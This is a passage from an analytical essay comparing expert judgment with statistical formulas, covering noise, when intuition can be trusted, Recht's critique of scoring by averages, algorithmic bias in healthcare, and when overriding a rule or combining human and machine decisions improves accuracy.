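The formulas *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of .80 if the cues are unrelated. If the cues have a correlation of .5, as test scores and grades might, the correlation between the formulas rises to .93. Applicants with high scores then tend to have high grades too, so it matters less which of the two a formula favors. Suppose *X* + 2*Y* has the best weights and a validity of .60. The validity of 2*X* + *Y* is then .93 × .60, or about .56. In the lens model, its *G* is .93.

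The argument fails when the cues are negatively correlated. If they correlate at −.5, the two formulas correlate at only .50, and using the wrong weights would halve the validity. The argument also fails if someone gets the direction of a cue wrong.

These results help explain why Burgess's parole score worked with one point for every factor. Experts still have the important job of choosing the cues. Dawes thought that people were much better at picking out and coding information than at combining it. One of his examples predicted marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they had sex. Among 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they had sex, compared with 2 of the 30 happy ones.

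Even a single well-chosen cue can predict better than experts. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74 percent of the time. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the correct prediction for 80 percent of the firms.

### Noise

Noise is variation in the answers people give to the same case. Two psychologists may read one patient's scores differently, and the same psychologist may read them differently on another day. Goldberg blamed boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, among other things. Noise is different from bias, which is error in the same direction across many cases. A formula has no noise, but it can be very biased.

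To measure noise, a researcher can run an audit in which many professionals judge the same cases independently. Goldberg's data work well for this purpose, since 29 psychologists rated the same 861 patients and each had to spread the ratings across the scale in the same proportions. When Goldberg averaged the 29 ratings for each patient, validity rose from .28 to .35. Averaging helps only if people disagree, so the size of the gain shows how much they disagreed. If *r* is the average correlation between two psychologists' ratings, then

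pooled validity / individual validity = √(29 / (1 + 28*r*)).

The ratio is .35 / .28, or 1.25, which makes *r* about .6. At that level of agreement, two psychologists would rank a random pair of patients in opposite orders nearly 30% of the time. A patient's rating therefore depended a good deal on which psychologist read the file.

Some of this disagreement was stable, because the psychologists weighted the scores differently. Some came from individual psychologists being inconsistent, but we can't tell exactly how much from these data, because the gap between the average *Rs* of .77 and 1 includes any subtle reading of the scores as well as inconsistency.

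Averaging the psychologists' ratings removed so much noise that modeling the average no longer helped. A model of the pooled ratings had a validity of .33, slightly below the .35 of the pooled ratings themselves. Pooling also improved on the typical psychologist more than modeling did. But pooling takes more work, because every psychologist has to judge every patient.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found signs of severe noise in hiring. They had records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel generated 10,000 sets of random positive weights and used each set to combine the same seven ratings for every candidate. The resulting scores reliably predicted job performance better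 than the psychologists' overall ratings did.

They also tried drawing new random weights for each candidate, which is about as inconsistent as a method can be. In two of the three samples, the psychologists' accuracy fell within the range this method produced. The evidence for noise is indirect, because consistently poor weights could also have lowered the psychologists' accuracy. But the result is hard to reconcile with the psychologists skillfully adjusting their weights to suit each candidate.

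### When experience helps

Grove and Meehl found that experience made little difference, even though practice should improve both an expert's weights and their consistency. Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when experience does make a difference in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman was known for experiments that exposed errors in intuition, and Klein for studies of experts who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

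They concluded that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that cues reliably predict outcomes, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a similar consensus in the field, that expertise in decisions is real but appears only under particular conditions.

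A regular environment can still involve luck. Collins, in *Expertise*, counts poker as regular, along with chess, because its cues are dependable even though a good player can lose a hand. Stock picking is different because a share's price should already reflect any public information about it.

The fire commanders Klein studied are an example of intuition that works. They rarely compared options, and usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out in the building in front of them, and changed it only if they saw a problem. They had more than ten years of real and simulated fires to draw on, and at a fire they could soon see whether a plan was working. However, researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, so the studies do not show how the commanders would compare with a formula.

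In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt that he knew each man and could predict his performance. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this confidence the "illusion of validity."

Parole interviewers work under similarly poor conditions. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated above .06 with failure, while a formula using the type of offense, past convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached .22. Even .22 is low, because much depends on chance events such as which old friends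 a parolee runs into. Interviewers also never learn how the prisoners who were refused parole would have behaved if released.

Some feedback is misleading. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a poor tip from certain customers, pays them less attention and so gets one. An admissions officer can likewise take a favored student's success as proof of good judgment, though the program itself may be the reason the student did well.

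People may learn little from feedback, even when it is honest and immediate, if it consists only of the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth examined learning experiments that averaged about 100 trials. After allowing for people's starting level and the type of task, they found no evidence that learning the outcomes improved performance. Performance did improve when people were told how the cues were related to the outcome. Luck can make a sensible prediction wrong or a foolish one right, so a single result is weak evidence about which weight to change. Learning the outcomes may still help in some tasks, as it perhaps did for the online volunteers who matched COMPAS.

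Weather forecasting comes close to meeting both conditions, because forecasters see the next day whether they were right. In four forecasting tasks that Kaufmann and Wittmann reviewed, replacing the forecasters with models of their own judgments produced no gain. Only four forecasters took part, two of them students, so the evidence is suggestive at best. But accuracy does vary widely between fields. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* reports an average validity of .22 in psychology and .58 in a mixed group of other professional areas.

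### How much insight would reverse the result

An expert can overcome both noise and poor weights if she knows enough that the cues don't capture, which means a large *C*. In the worked example, the admissions officer's accuracy is 0.384 + 0.48 × *C* when the *C* term is included. She would match the formula that copies her weights if *C* were 0.20, and the best formula if *C* were 0.45.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged .05 across all tasks, .09 in field studies and .17 for experts. The figure for experts contradicts a claim by Dawes and colleagues that the part of judgment a weighted sum leaves out is unrelated to accuracy. That part added about .06 to the experts' validity, which nearly offset the loss from their inconsistency, so models of the experts were only .01 more accurate than the experts themselves.

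The best weights still predicted far better than the experts, with an average validity of .74 against the experts' .49 on the same tasks. With the experts' other averages unchanged, *C* would have to be about .86 for them to match the best weights. The .74 is somewhat inflated because the weights were fitted to the same cases, but no plausible correction would lower it to .49.

The low averages for *C* probably understate what people can contribute. Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the many laboratory papers that did not report it. Noise in individual ratings can also lower *C*, which rose from .08 to .13 when Goldberg averaged the ratings of his 29 psychologists.

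The design of the tasks matters too. In most of them the researcher gave people a fixed list of facts, which left little room to notice anything else. *C* averaged .03 in those tasks but .13 where people had to find or assess the cues themselves. Among tasks with more than three cues, people who did this were also more accurate, with a validity of .62 against .46. A doctor at the bedside or a judge in a courtroom also has to find or assess the cues, although that alone does not prove that either sees anything useful.

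*C* is also an average over many cases, and Recht argues that judging by averages favors formulas from the start. A broken leg may matter a lot to the person who has it, but one in a thousand cases barely changes a correlation.

A rule can sometimes include what an expert has noticed. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and drew out a set of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then built a program to teach the cues to new nurses. A designer could also put these cues into a formula, but it is much harder to include a fact so rare that nobody has thought to list it.

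## The case for judgment: what the comparisons leave out

Many defenders of judgment accept that formulas have usually matched or beaten experts, but they object to how researchers compared the two. They argue that scoring by averages favors the formula, and that courts and hospitals have duties to people that a count of correct predictions doesn't measure.

### Why averages favor the rule

Recht gives the complaint about averages a mathematical form. Suppose a rule and an expert both predict whether people will reoffend, and both see only a fixed set of recorded facts about each person, such as age, offense and past convictions. Call these facts *x*. A method that uses only *x* has to make the same prediction for everyone with the same record. The argument then has five steps:

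1. Choose a scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*), the points a method earns for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. Let *y* be 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. For simple accuracy, a correct prediction earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing.
2. Sort the *N* people into groups with identical records. Let *n*ₓ be the number of people in a group and *q*ₓ the share of them who reoffend.
3. Everyone in a group gets the same prediction, *p*ₓ, so the group's average score is *q*ₓ × *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) × *S*(*p*ₓ, 0).
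4. The average over all the people is the sum of these group scores, each multiplied by the group's share of the total:

   average score = Σ (*n*ₓ / *N*) × [*q*ₓ × *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) × *S*(*p*ₓ, 0)]

5. Each *p*ₓ affects only its own group's score. The best method therefore picks, for each group, the prediction that makes that group's score highest, and this depends only on *q*ₓ and the scoring function.

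Since *q*ₓ is a rate someone could find by counting, a statistical rule is the best method under any scoring function. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of metric determines which procedure is best.

If 70 of 100 people with identical records reoffend, predicting "yes" for all of them is right 70 times. An expert might instead try to match the known rate by saying "yes" at random 70 percent of the time. On average, she would be right about 49 of the 70 who reoffend and 9 of the 30 who don't, or 58 in all. Unless she can tell the people apart, each switch from "yes" to "no" lowers her expected number of correct predictions by 0.4.

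The same thing happens when forecasters give probabilities. Under the Brier score, a common measure, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Forecasting 0.7 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible, while forecasting 1 for everyone gives 0.30.

An expert may feel that some of the 100 are different. Meehl accepted that a clinician can notice something unusual, but he wanted to check how often such hunches proved right. His 1954 book ends, "always the actuary will have the final word." Recht thinks this is because everyone has already agreed to measure success the actuary's way.

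However, the proof applies only to the best rule in hindsight, which is chosen using the outcomes of the same people whose behavior it is supposed to predict. A real designer has to estimate the rates from earlier cases, perhaps in another place. If only 40 percent of people with this record reoffended where the designer worked, the rule would predict "no" for all 100 and be right 30 times, whereas a local parole officer tossing a coin would be right about 50 times.

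The proof also does not apply to a person who knows more than *x*. Suppose ten of the 100 have moved in with a steady relative, the records omit this, and only two of the ten reoffend. An officer who says "no" for these ten and "yes" for the other 90 is right 76 times. A statistician could match her by adding this fact to the formula, but only if someone had recorded it.

For these reasons, the proof cannot explain the historical record by itself. Sarbin's counselors had interviews that the equation lacked, and Wittman chose the weights for the shock therapy scale by judgment. The experts could have won both contests without contradicting the proof, so their losses are evidence about experts as well as about the scoring.

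Recht adds that rules become less accurate as populations change. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, but medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. Grove and Meehl answer that change also misleads experts, whose hunches come from past cases, and they urge rechecking any formula that is several years old. Their reply is fair as long as someone does the rechecking, because a rule fixed in advance keeps giving the old answers after conditions change, while an expert may notice the change.

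### The unique person

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial," in a passage that Recht quotes. Allport denied that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then any particular one has an 80 percent chance of doing so. He thought each was either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that someone who knew all the causes at work in the delinquent's life could say which, barring accidents.

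But nobody knows all the causes, and the percentage is for people who have to decide without knowing them. In *The clinical trial*, Hill (1952), an epidemiologist and early advocate of randomized trials, asked doctors who used this argument how they could learn anything from earlier patients if every patient is unique. A doctor who prefers a treatment because it worked in two or three cases is also relying on frequencies, but from a tiny sample.

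Grove and Meehl argue that percentages matter even when a decision concerns one person. They give the example of a patient who is considering a risky operation and asks how often it works and how many people die. Few patients would be satisfied if the surgeon replied that they were unique and that percentages were beside the point. Grove and Meehl also imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers. One has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. The prisoner will either live or die, but he would be foolish not to care which revolver he picked up.

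A defender of judgment could answer that a good clinician works out how one particular life fits together instead of counting cases. Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician can predict accurately this way only with a fairly complete theory, access to the facts it requires, and good measurements of those facts. Astronomers have all this, but Grove and Meehl think no social science does. The clinician would also have to guess at future events, such as a lost job or a chance meeting. A rate from past cases already reflects how often such events happened to similar people.

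They concede one difficulty, the reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups at once, and each group has its own correct rate. Meehl used himself as an example. An actuary estimating his chance of dying within a year could start with the rate for white men aged 75. The actuary would raise the estimate after learning that Meehl has a damaged heart valve, lower it after learning that he walks five miles a day and has quit smoking, and raise it again after learning that part of his heart is enlarged.

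The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group that still has enough cases to give a stable rate. Grove and Meehl object that stability is a matter of degree. With a rate of 70 percent, the standard error, or typical error due to chance, is about 1.4 percentage points in a group of 1,000 people but 14 points in a group of ten. Groups also shrink quickly as more facts are used to define them. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of men in Burgess's Joliet table. A point score avoids this problem by assuming that each fact adds the same amount whatever the others are, which may not be true.

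So two competent designers can give the same man different risks without either making a mistake. This undermines any claim that a score is the person's one true probability, but it does not make judgment better, because an expert also has to decide which earlier patients resemble this one, and usually does so without saying how. The problem is more serious in one respect for a rule fixed in advance. Its designer chooses the groups once for everyone, so a man who thinks he belongs in a different group has nobody to persuade.

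### What a hearing can add

Courts normally let people speak before deciding what to do with them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can add, using 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case a magistrate heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, then decided whether to recommend release on a personal bond or require cash bail.

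The team used court data to look for short decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions) that reproduced the decisions of each of 21 magistrates. Many trees fit about equally well, so the team collected all the good ones. About 18 percent of decisions did not match any of them.

The team read the paperwork for 100 of these unexplained decisions. Every one involved an error in a form, or else charges in another county or details of the case that were missing from the data. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. Two family assault cases looked alike in the data, but the violence was worse in one, and the magistrate granted a personal bond only in the other.

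Magistrates were evidently responding to facts about individuals that a rule built from the court's data would miss. But Manchanda and colleagues did not test whether the magistrates' decisions turned out better, and they also found a lot of inconsistency. When they matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Details missing from the data could explain some of the disagreement, but they should affect both figures, so the gap probably reflects differences between magistrates.

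For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables in the model. This does not prove discrimination, because race may be a proxy for facts missing from the data. But magistrates who are free to consider the whole person can also act on prejudice.

Manchanda and colleagues argue that people need recourse, meaning someone to turn to when a record is wrong or the circumstances are unusual, and they do not propose replacing judges. They note that errors in criminal justice data are common. If a man has a false conviction on his record, a rule will give him the wrong score every time. Someone needs the authority to hear him and correct the record, but that person does not need discretion over the outcome, since a court could correct the facts and then apply the rule.

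Some people object that scoring a person is degrading, however accurate the score. Grove and Meehl reply that a doctor who chooses penicillin because studies favor it can still be kind to the patient. In their view, caring about someone means choosing whatever is most likely to help, and a practitioner who picks a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting their own feelings first. This is convincing in medicine, where doctor and patient want the same thing, but less so in a bail court, which may detain a defendant to protect other people. The defendant has reason to want a chance to answer the case against him, even if his answer does not improve the forecast.

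The comparisons also leave out mercy. A judge might release a man because his child is dying, even though she considers him a poor risk. A study that scored her decision as a forecast would count it as a mistake if he missed court. There is a good argument for writing this exception into the rule, because every parent in that position would then benefit. But nobody can list every hardship that might deserve mercy. Discretion lets judges respond to hardships the rule omits, though who receives mercy may then depend on which judge hears the case.

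The need for explanation is a weaker reason to prefer judgment. Anyone can check how a short point score was added up, while the reasons a judge gives may not be the ones that moved her. However, a defendant may also want to know why it is right to count his age or work history against him, and he cannot learn that from the arithmetic.

### Predicting the wrong thing well

A rule can predict its target accurately and still serve the wrong aim. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, comparing its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their later costs and medical records.

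The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, those costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the program was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, and the scores substantially understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients'. At the cutoff for automatic referral to the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

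The two results fit together because less is spent on the care of Black patients than on that of equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the gap averages $1,801 per year, so an accurate forecast of costs had to understate Black patients' needs. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transportation and work, and to Black patients' relationships with doctors, including lower trust.

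To measure the effect, the team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the automatic cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new algorithms on the same kinds of data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each one ranked highest:

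| Target | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first target to the last, even though all three targets sound reasonable and each algorithm predicted the others' targets fairly well.

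A comparison of the kind Meehl reviewed would not have exposed the error, because it measures the expert and the formula against the same outcome. Beating doctors at forecasting costs would not have been evidence that the algorithm chose the right patients. The same problem arises outside medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police look, and that hiring algorithms may predict supervisors' ratings, which can be biased. Supervisors' ratings were also the usual measure of job performance in the research that favored formulas for hiring.

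Doctors did little to correct the mistake. They reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile and could enroll those they thought would benefit. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9 percent. The study does not show whom the doctors would have picked without the algorithm.

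Changing the target worked much better. The manufacturer used its own data on 3.7 million patients to confirm the bias, then worked with the team on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced that gap by 84 percent. Designers can correct a bad target for everyone at once, but someone first has to question the target, and the formula's accuracy gives them no reason to do so.

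### Problems without a list of answers

Some of Meehl's readers thought he wanted to do away with clinicians. According to Recht, Meehl's *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?* (1958, reprinting a 1957 article) had already made clear that he did not. His claim covered questions with a short list of possible answers, and someone has to write that list.

A parole board, for example, may consider only whether to release a man or hold him. Suppose a board member reads his file, notices that all his earlier violations followed evenings with the same friends, and finds him a job and a room in another town. She has given the board a third option, and the parole table may predict its outcome poorly because most of the men in the table went home after release.

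Grove and Meehl would answer that choosing a plan still involves a prediction, because anyone who chooses one, even a plan to do nothing, must believe that it improves the chances of a good result. They apply this even to a therapist who stays silent at some point in a session and would defend the choice by saying that silence usually works. They are right that every plan depends on a prediction. But we can use predictions to compare only the plans that someone has thought of, and a new plan has no past results to count.

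Which problems count as open-ended can also change. Recht recalls that in 1986 Meehl found computers could barely recognize printed characters, whereas large language models can now process detailed health records. Rules can therefore use much more of what an expert sees than they could in 1954, which weakens any defense of judgment based on what machines cannot read.

Recht worries more about institutions forcing open questions into multiple-choice form so that a machine can answer them. If the parole board's software accepts only "release" or "hold," the member has nowhere to enter the job in another town. The software's hit rate could stay high even if the board stopped looking for such arrangements.

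### When experts stop deciding

Rules may also erode the skill of the people who follow them. Recht warns that practitioners who constantly defer to their apps can lose expertise, and that the drudgery of following rules makes people complacent. He cites a 2011 book by Klein, who studied the fire commanders, but gives no measurements. The danger is plausible if Kahneman and Klein are right that good intuition takes long practice with quick feedback, because people who stop making their own forecasts no longer get feedback on them.

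How much this matters depends on which skill experts lose. If they only get worse at combining facts in their heads, the loss may be small, since experience made little difference to how well they did against formulas. Losing the ability to observe would be more serious. The formula for Hodgkin's disease could not have worked without pathologists who knew how to read the slides. Experts can keep practicing this skill if they continue to supply the facts that a formula combines.

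Part of the appeal of formulas is that they need fewer experts. Grove and Meehl report Meehl's estimate that a Veterans Administration case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. To explain why professionals resist formulas, they imagine telling 20 social workers who write reports for judges that two of them could do the job under a statistician's supervision. A clerk could still count the formula's hits and misses and notice if its accuracy fell, but the two remaining social workers would have to find out why and decide what the next formula should include.

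## The case for a rule that a person may overrule

Many institutions that adopt a rule let someone overrule it in particular cases. This works better than the rule alone only if people are good at choosing when to overrule it.

### The professor in the hip cast

Meehl illustrated the case for overrides in 1954 with the example of a sociologist whose formula predicts who will go to the cinema on a given night. It gives Professor X an 84 percent chance of going this Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody who knew this would still use the 84 percent estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that its designer didn't think them worth including.

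Grove and Meehl argue that such rare facts matter, because a wrong prediction still matters to the person concerned and because there are many different rare facts. If 50 facts could each make a formula's prediction wrong, and each turned up independently in one case in 1,000, about one case in 20 would contain at least one of them. A designer cannot list them all in advance, but a person may recognize one when it appears.

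### What an override has to achieve

Suppose a rule makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. A person reviews the cases and overrides the rule in 100 of them. Each override reverses the rule's prediction, so in each of those 100 cases exactly one of the two, the person or the rule, is right.

If 45 of the overrides are right, the person corrects 45 mistakes but spoils 55 correct predictions, and the total falls to 690. If 60 are right, the total rises to 720. In general, when *c* out of *n* overrides are right, the total changes by 2*c* − *n*, so overrides help only if more than half are right.

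Being right in more than half of the overrides is hard. The rule is wrong in 30 percent of cases, so someone who overrode 100 cases at random would be right in about 30 and reduce the total number of correct decisions from 700 to about 660. Someone who was right in 45 would be much better than chance at spotting the rule's mistakes, but would still reduce the total to 690. The task is harder with a more accurate rule, because there are fewer mistakes to find.

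Grove and Meehl used this arithmetic to answer clinicians who cite the broken leg as a reason to trust their own judgment. When a clinician and a formula agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. Clinicians seldom beat formulas overall, so they usually can't have been right in most of the disagreements. Grove and Meehl think clinicians miss this because they remember the formula's mistakes that they could have prevented but forget its correct predictions that they would have overruled.

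The requirement of more than half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The parole board member described earlier thinks releasing a man who violates parole is three times as bad as holding one who would have behaved. If the rule recommends release, she should override it whenever she thinks the risk of violation is above 25 percent, so most of her overrides could be needless detentions. If the rule recommends holding a man, she should release him only if she is more than 75 percent sure that he will behave.

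### How bad overrides cancel good ones

Grove and Meehl concede that their argument has a gap. Most disagreements between a clinician and a formula may have nothing to do with special facts. The clinician may simply have weighted the usual facts badly or inconsistently. A few excellent overrides could then disappear among many poor ones, as in this example:

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Change in total |
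|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact the rule omits | 20 | 18 | 2 | +16 |
| Ordinary disagreement | 80 | 32 | 48 | −16 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The rule and the person together are right 700 times, exactly as often as the rule alone, because the first kind of override adds as many correct answers as the second removes. The total alone therefore doesn't show that some overrides help. Allowing only the first kind would raise it to 716. If clinicians instead became wary of acting on special facts but kept weighting the usual ones in their own way, it would fall to 684.

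Telling the two kinds apart is harder than it looks in the hip cast example. Grove and Meehl point out that both the fact and its effect are nearly certain there, since anyone can see that the professor is in a cast and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast cannot go out to the cinema. In most predictions about behavior, both are uncertain.

Suppose a parole table gives a man a 15 percent risk of violating parole, and a neighbor tells his parole officer that he has started drinking again. The officer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the neighbor is right, and that 60 percent of men like this who start drinking go on to violate parole. If the original 15 percent applies when the neighbor is wrong, the man's risk is

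0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.465.

The report has tripled the man's estimated risk, so the officer has good reason to visit him. But the risk is still below 50%, so a prediction that he will violate parole would probably be wrong.

Grove and Meehl therefore advise clinicians to accept that the formula usually does better, and to override it only for a strong reason. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this advice, though researchers have since measured how well bail judges and other officials use overrides. An agency could enforce the advice by requiring staff who override a rule to name a fact that the rule does not use. This would prevent overrides that merely reweigh the facts in the rule, but a determined official can nearly always find a new fact to mention.

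Some institutions limit the number of overrides instead. US prisons typically use a scoring form to assign each prisoner a custody level, such as minimum or maximum, which staff can then change. *Findings in Prison Classification and Risk Assessment*, a brief from the National Institute of Corrections, recommends that staff use their professional judgment to change the level for 5 to 15 percent of prisoners. A limit like this reduces the harm from bad overrides but doesn't make overrides more accurate. In the yes-or-no example, if only 40 percent of overrides are right, 50 overrides reduce the number of correct predictions by 10, and 150 reduce it by 30.

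### Saving overrides for the cases that matter

When overrides are limited, using one now may leave none for a more important case later. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem based on services for homeless people. In each period, two households need the same place in transitional housing, which is scarcer than emergency shelter and offers more support. The rule gives the place to the needier household. A caseworker can override the rule and give it to the other household, but only a fixed number of times before a deadline.

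An override is worthwhile if the less needy household would benefit more from the place, and the gain is the difference between the two households' benefits. The model assumes that benefit is unrelated to need, so half the time the needier household would also benefit more and an override would gain nothing.

The best policy is to override whenever the gain is at least as large as a threshold:

threshold = expected future gains with *k* overrides left − expected future gains with *k* − 1 left.

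The threshold for using an override is the value of keeping one more for later. It falls as the deadline approaches, because there are fewer chances left to use it. It is also lower when the caseworker has more overrides left. In the last period the threshold is zero, so any gain justifies an override.

The simplest case has two periods and one override. If the caseworker saves the override, she has a 50 percent chance of finding a use for it in the second period. Suppose that use would bring an average gain of 1. Saving the override is then worth 0.5 on average, so she should use it in the first period only for a gain of at least 0.5.

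If the gains follow an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones progressively rarer, she will use the override in the first period about 30 percent of the time. Her expected gain is 0.80. She would average 0.75 if she used the override at the first opportunity, however small the gain, and 0.875 if she could see both periods in advance.

It is worth waiting longer to use an override when a few gains are very large. Pokharel and colleagues compared two cases with the same average benefit from housing but more unequal benefits in the second. In the first period, the threshold for using an override was a gain of 0.37 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. If an override in that period would gain 0.5, the caseworker should therefore use it in the first case and save it in the second.

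They also simulated a caseworker who could override the rule five times in 20 periods. The best policy was to save most of the overrides until near the end if a few gains were enormous, and to use them at a nearly constant rate if the gains were more alike.

Patience is worthwhile when a few cases matter far more than the rest, for example when a place in transitional housing would get a family out of immediate danger. High stakes alone do not justify it, because if every gain were ten times as large, the threshold for overriding would also be ten times as high, and the caseworker would override exactly as often.

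The model leaves out the problem that worried Grove and Meehl, because its caseworker always knows the exact gain and never makes a mistaken override. Real caseworkers have to allow for error as well as scarcity. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that the threshold could apply to the expected gain. If a caseworker sees a possible gain of 1 but thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that it is real, and would lose nothing if it is not, the expected gain is 0.4, so in the two-period example she should save the override.

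### What caseworkers did in St. Louis

The same team had already studied real decisions in *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), which examined 12,546 placements of households entering homeless services in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014. Caseworkers had no explicit formula for deciding which service each household got, so the team inferred a simple rule from their decisions, using decision trees no more than four questions deep. For example, one tree assigned transitional housing to households headed by a man with a monthly income of $666.50 or less if he had called the city's hotline before or was younger than 23.

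Caseworkers departed from the inferred rule in 3,065 placements, or 24 percent. In 688 of these, they gave transitional housing to a household that would have gone to a shelter under the rule, and in 749 they did the reverse. Both groups of households tended to be less vulnerable than others for whom the rule recommended the same service. The remaining departures involved other services, such as homelessness prevention.

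The team also estimated how much transitional housing would reduce each household's chance of becoming homeless again. The upgraded households stood to benefit more than groups of the same size drawn at random from everyone the rule would have sent to a shelter. The caseworkers had no such estimates, so they apparently recognized households that would benefit more than average.

Caseworkers showed no clear skill in choosing which households to move down. Those households stood to lose about as much as a random group would have, whereas caseworkers who chose well would have picked households with less to lose. Pokharel and colleagues nonetheless take this as a sign that caseworkers avoided doing harm. Some of these moves may not have been choices, because a household has to go to a shelter if transitional housing is full.

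Even the successful upgrades are not clear evidence for discretion. A larger statistical model predicted the caseworkers' decisions much better than the simple trees did, with the AUC for shelter placements rising from .76 to .95. Much of what looked like discretion was therefore regular enough for a more detailed rule to reproduce.

In their 2026 paper, Pokharel and colleagues looked at when the departures happened. An extra 4.4 exits from transitional housing in the previous week, a typical variation, were associated with 19 percent lower odds of moving a household down to a shelter. The odds of an upgrade were 10 percent higher, although that result could be due to chance. This pattern fits the model, in which a caseworker with more places available should set a lower threshold, but it also fits the simpler explanation that caseworkers fill places when they become free.

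The odds of departing from the rule were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and higher in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in most other months. The team connects this to the model's prediction that caseworkers will use more overrides early on when the gains from overriding are fairly similar. That prediction is weak, because in the model's own examples overrides were spread almost evenly across periods. Households that had waited over the weekend may instead have been harder to place by Monday. Nobody recorded an actual limit on overrides, so these data can't show whether caseworkers were rationing them.

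### When a person and a machine together beat both

An override system can improve on the person without improving on the rule. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what it takes to beat both. In their setup a person makes a judgment, a machine makes its own, and someone then reaches a final decision, usually the same person after seeing the machine's answer. Assume for now that the final decision never changes an answer on which the person and the machine agree. Two conditions are then necessary and sufficient:

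1. When the final decision follows the person against the machine, it is right more often than wrong. Otherwise the machine alone would do at least as well.
2. When the final decision follows the machine against the person, it is right more often than wrong. Otherwise the person alone would do at least as well.

The first condition is that the team must outperform the machine alone, which means the person's overrides must correct more errors than they introduce. If the machine is more accurate than the person, this is the only condition that matters, because a team that outperforms the machine also outperforms the person.

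Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven medical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the machine's answer and then made a final diagnosis. Endoscopists who examined video clips of bowel lesions did better with the machine than they or the machine did alone. Radiologists who read knee scans improved slightly on their first answers but would have done better if they had accepted the machine's answer every time.

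| | Bowel lesions | Knee scans |
|---|---|---|
| Kept own answer against the machine: right | 954 | 202 |
| Kept own answer against the machine: wrong | 251 | 238 |
| Switched to the machine's answer: right | 827 | 46 |
| Switched to the machine's answer: wrong | 540 | 21 |
| Clinicians' accuracy alone (%) | 77 | 76 |
| Machine's accuracy alone (%) | 73 | 80 |
| Accuracy of the final diagnosis (%) | 80 | 77 |

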